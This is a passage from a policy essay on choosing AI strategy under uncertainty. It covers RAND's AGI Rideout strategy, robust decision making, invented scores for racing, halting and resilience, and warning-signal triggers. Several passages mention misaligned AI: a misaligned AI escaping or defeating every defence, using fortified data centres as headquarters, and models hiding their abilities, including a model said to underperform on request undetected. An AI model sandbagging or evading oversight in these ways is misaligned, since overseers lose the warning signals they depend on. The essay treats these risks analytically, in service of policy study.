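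The lack of a sound basis for estimating the risk is a bigger problem when choosing between precautions. With the original invented values, a government that put the risk at 2% should let development continue, one that put it at 5% should slow it down, and one that accepted Bengio's 20% should halt it. Well-informed people have given estimates in all three ranges, and none of them can show that the others are wrong.

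## The AGI Rideout strategy: policies for several possible futures

A government that cannot tell whether the risk from superintelligence is 2% or 20% can look for a policy that works tolerably well in both cases. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed one for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the country to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning a race against China, and to keep as many options open as it can, whatever course AI takes.

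AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In RAND's 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, Mueller explained that he and his colleagues use the term loosely for AI that is at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of tasks and can improve itself with little human help. This is a lower standard than superintelligence. He added that most of their argument would apply to any advanced AI with similar abilities.

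### What the strategy recommends

Frelinger and Mueller worry about the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Even if this belief is false, a government that holds it may skip safety work to get ahead, or start a war with a rival that seems likely to build AGI first.

The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, many people feared a surprise attack that would destroy one side's nuclear weapons before that side could use them. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had weapons that would survive a first strike, so their leaders could wait in a crisis. Mueller hopes for a similar change in the competition over AI. He and Frelinger compare that competition to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where the crew can't control the current and mainly has to keep the boat upright.

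Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt, and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, their plan includes fortifying infrastructure, spreading it out, adding spare capacity and protecting key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help speed up work on countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad. The strategy doesn't restrict how fast companies may develop AI, and Frelinger and Mueller reject attacks on a rival's data centres.

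In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), their colleague Jim Mitre had warned against focusing on a single danger. A crash programme to build AGI might keep the United States ahead but provoke China into racing. A moratorium might prevent a rogue AI from escaping but allow China or another country to get ahead and weaponise the technology.

The Rideout strategy assumes that any advantage from AGI will arrive slowly enough for a country that has fallen behind to respond, and that rivals will recognise defensive measures as defensive. The blog's reviewer doubts the second assumption, because Chinese leaders might see fortified data centres as preparation for a conflict. The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be cheap, and suspects that new agencies might slow the government down. These doubts are reasonable, but a rival has less to gain from striking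 first at a country that is harder to attack, whatever it thinks of that country's motives.

Another drawback of fortification is that a data centre that can survive a missile strike could also give misaligned AIs the secure headquarters that Karnofsky describes. The owners could install shutdown controls that work from outside, but would then have to stop a foreign attacker from using them. Frelinger and Mueller focus on conflict between states, so a government that also feared misaligned AI would have to add protections against it.

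### How robust decision making works

To find out whether a strategy really suits many futures, a government could test it with robust decision making. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed this method for long-term problems, such as climate change, where experts can't agree on the probabilities. It usually has five steps:

1. Analysts and decision-makers list the possible policies, the results they care about and the facts nobody knows.
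2. The analysts use a computer model to estimate how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the unknown facts.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again.
5. They choose signals that would show the dangerous conditions approaching, and decide in advance how the policy should change if a signal appears.

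Lempert's method starts with a policy and looks for the futures that would make it fail, whereas conventional analysts predict the future and then look for the policy that suits it best. People who disagree about nearly every probability can still use Lempert's results, because they only have to decide whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to justify changing the policy.

Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency in southern California. In 2010 they reported that the agency's existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, if climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, or if less rain soaked into the groundwater. Letting the agency update its plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes, and a better version eliminated more than 80%. In that version, the agency would expand groundwater storage and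 water recycling early, monitor the balance between supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and storm-water capture only if it foresaw a shortage.

The agency could start with measures that were useful in most climates and leave the others until there was evidence they were needed, so it didn't need to know in advance how dry California would become.

### Three policies in five invented futures

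Suppose a government is considering three AI policies. It could race to build the most advanced AI, join an international halt, or let development continue while it strengthens its defences and its ability to recover from accidents. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100, and the government considers 50 acceptable.

| Future | Race | Halt | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly and causes little harm | 90 | 30 | 75 |
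| AI causes frequent accidents | 35 | 70 | 60 |
| A rival cheats on any agreement | 80 | 10 | 55 |
| A misaligned AI attacks, but people can contain it | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| A misaligned superintelligence could defeat every defence | 0 | 60 | 5 |

Racing is acceptable in two futures, halting in three and resilience in four. Resilience isn't the best policy in any of them, so someone who knew which future was coming would always choose to race or halt. It might still be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know. Under maximin, halting is the best choice because its worst score is 10, compared with 5 for resilience and 0 for racing.

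Counting acceptable futures is a poor way to make the final choice, because the count depends on how the analyst divides them up. If she split the first future into ten versions, resilience would be acceptable in 13 of 14 futures, although nothing about the world had changed. The futures are more useful for finding where a policy fails. Resilience fails in the fifth future, so the government can ask how likely that future would have to be before it should prefer a halt.

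Suppose the other four futures are equally likely. Resilience averages 62.5 across them and halting averages 45. If p is the probability of the fifth future, resilience has the higher expected score when

62.5(1 − p) + 5p > 45(1 − p) + 60p,

which means p is below about 24%. But a scale from 0 to 100 may treat the loss of the whole future too lightly. If resilience scored −1,000 in the fifth future instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 1.6%. The people who disagree about resilience can now see that they mainly disagree about the probability of one future and how bad it would be.

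The government can also revise the policy by building resilience now, preparing for a halt, and agreeing on a signal that would trigger one. The preparations lower the policy's score by five points in each of the first four futures. In the fifth, the revised policy scores 50 if the signal appears in time and the halt works. Its scores are then 70, 55, 50, 55 and 50, so it is acceptable in all five futures. If the signal appears too late, the policy still fails in the fifth future. If the signal appears by mistake in the first future, the government gives up much of the benefit of harmless AI until it discovers the error.

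### Signals that trigger a change

Several recent proposals include parts of this approach. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the Noahpinion blog, proposes that governments set thresholds in advance for when automating AI research would pose severe risks. If developers crossed a threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Developers could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster.

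In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and security experts to discuss which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous. They also discussed "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking whichever future arrived. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compared six broad strategies for the United States and identified several such actions that the country could take before choosing among them.

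A signal may be strong enough to justify one response but far too weak to justify another. Some strategists want the United States and China to deter each other from racing by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack.

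Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a country could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet they want an intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications early. The blog's reviewer sees this as a contradiction in the Rideout strategy, but the two positions are more consistent than that suggests. A new kind of drone has to leave the laboratory for tests, where satellites may see it, while an improvement in a model may leave no trace outside the company. A false alarm about the drone would lead to some unnecessary spending on air defences, whereas a false alarm about AGI could lead one country to bomb another. But the intelligence centre might not be able to detect a misaligned AI that its developer hadn't deployed.

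### Resilience without agreement about AI

Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer policies that would stay useful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which includes their low-ceiling claim about forecasting and persuasion, they recommend, for example, reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and helping defenders use AI. They oppose drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming and will be hard to control, because these could do serious damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

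*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without adopting Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI. It proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy because leading experts disagree about how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it will be. Resilience means the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It requires preparing for shocks in advance rather than waiting to see what happens.

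There is also a commercial argument for resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and closely connected. He argues that countries should compete for the benefits left after losses from those accidents. In a hypothetical example, one country gains 100 a year from AI but loses 60 to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains 80 a year and loses 20. The second country catches up four years after it starts and then pulls ahead. A country that loses the race to build advanced AI could therefore still do better in the end.

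Kapoor and Narayanan would agree with much of this, but they disagree with Frelinger and Mueller about how much control people have over technology. Frelinger and Mueller treat technical progress as something governments can barely influence. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea that technology follows its own course, and they expect institutions to strongly influence how quickly people adopt AI. They also think of resilience mainly as something that spreads through society, while the Rideout strategy gives more attention to military defences and the survival of a national industry.

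Open models are a harder case for Kapoor and Narayanan. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone. This argument is strong if defenders can make good use of widely available models. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and if that model were both misaligned and extremely capable, its release would be a disaster. By their own standard, releasing every model would depend too much on one view of AI, and releasing weaker models while testing stronger ones for longer would depend on it less.

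### If no defence would work

Resilience fails in the future that Yudkowsky and Soares consider most important, where a superintelligence could defeat every defence. Backup power stations and well-trained emergency teams would only slightly delay a country's defeat. Even if resilience worked in most other futures, it would not be safe to rely on, because failure in this one would be fatal.

The comparison with nuclear strategy makes this worry more pressing. Nuclear weapons didn't improve themselves, so each superpower had years to protect its arsenal against the other's latest missiles. The blog's reviewer points out that AI might improve itself too fast for defenses to keep up, in which case riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly argues that nuclear weapons would give a country time to make its deterrent more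 secure, but that a country without comparable AI could not do this fast enough.

Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible. Leaders should make trade-offs only among the permissible strategies, rather than balance these risks against national advantage. In the invented example, this would rule out racing and the original version of resilience if the fifth future were a credible threat. It might also rule out the halt, because a rival that cheated could build the same superintelligence in secret. The revised policy would be permissible only if its signal could be trusted.

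Supporters of resilience can reply that people will probably meet weaker AIs before one that could defeat every defence, and that those AIs would give early warning. Governments could wait for that warning and then take steps that they can reverse if the alarm proves false, which would mean giving up less than if they halted everything now. OpenAI took a reversible step like this on a small scale when it paused some of its work in August 2026 and later resumed it.

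This reply works only if the signal appears before people lose the ability to act. That means AI must improve gradually enough, and dangerous models must not hide what they can do. Astra can underperform on request without being caught, which is a reason for concern. People also have to agree on what the signal means, which may be difficult, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

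The government then has to act quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI, in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected AGI to give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Agreeing on a trigger in advance could save officials some time.

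Finally, the response has to work on other countries too. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory, the mathematics of how rivals respond to each other, to model two states deciding whether to restrain their AI development. Inspections become less effective at preventing cheating as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it. An agreement might therefore be weakest just when the signal appears. The researchers recommend setting up verification early, including registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports. A state needs to know what its own companies are doing before it can prove to a rival that it is keeping its promises.

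If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, there would be about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four held. These figures are again invented, and the conditions aren't independent, since an AI that hid its abilities would also make it harder for people to agree on the danger and act in time. Preparation can improve the odds, and so can setting the trigger well below the level of ability that people fear, though an earlier trigger would also cause more false alarms. Someone who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps should want the trigger so early that the policy starts to resemble the halt.

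### Has anyone tested AI policies this way?

No published study appears to have applied robust decision making to superintelligence with a working model. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from Cold War history, and the blog's reviewer describes their strategy as a conceptual proposal. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, share the method's starting point. They argue that nobody can know AI's exact path and that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans, but they don't test particular policies.

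A RAND mathematical comparison of strategies in the race to AGI suggests that countries will continue to have incentives to speed up. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race as a series of games and found that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. These models help explain what rivals might do, given what they stand to gain or lose. An analyst using Lempert's method would also vary those gains and losses, the speed of AI progress and the strength of defences thousands of times, and look for the combinations that made each policy fail.

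A model for AI would be much harder to build than the one for California's water. Hydrologists can check their models against decades of measurements of rain and rivers. Nobody has a similar record for the main point in dispute, which is how greater intelligence turns into the power to defeat human defences. Analysts could test the same policy in several rival models to see whether it failed in all of them. This might at least show which disagreements affect the choice of policy. But the results would depend on what the analysts thought to include. If none of the models allowed an AI to hide its abilities, the warning signal would look far more reliable than it is.
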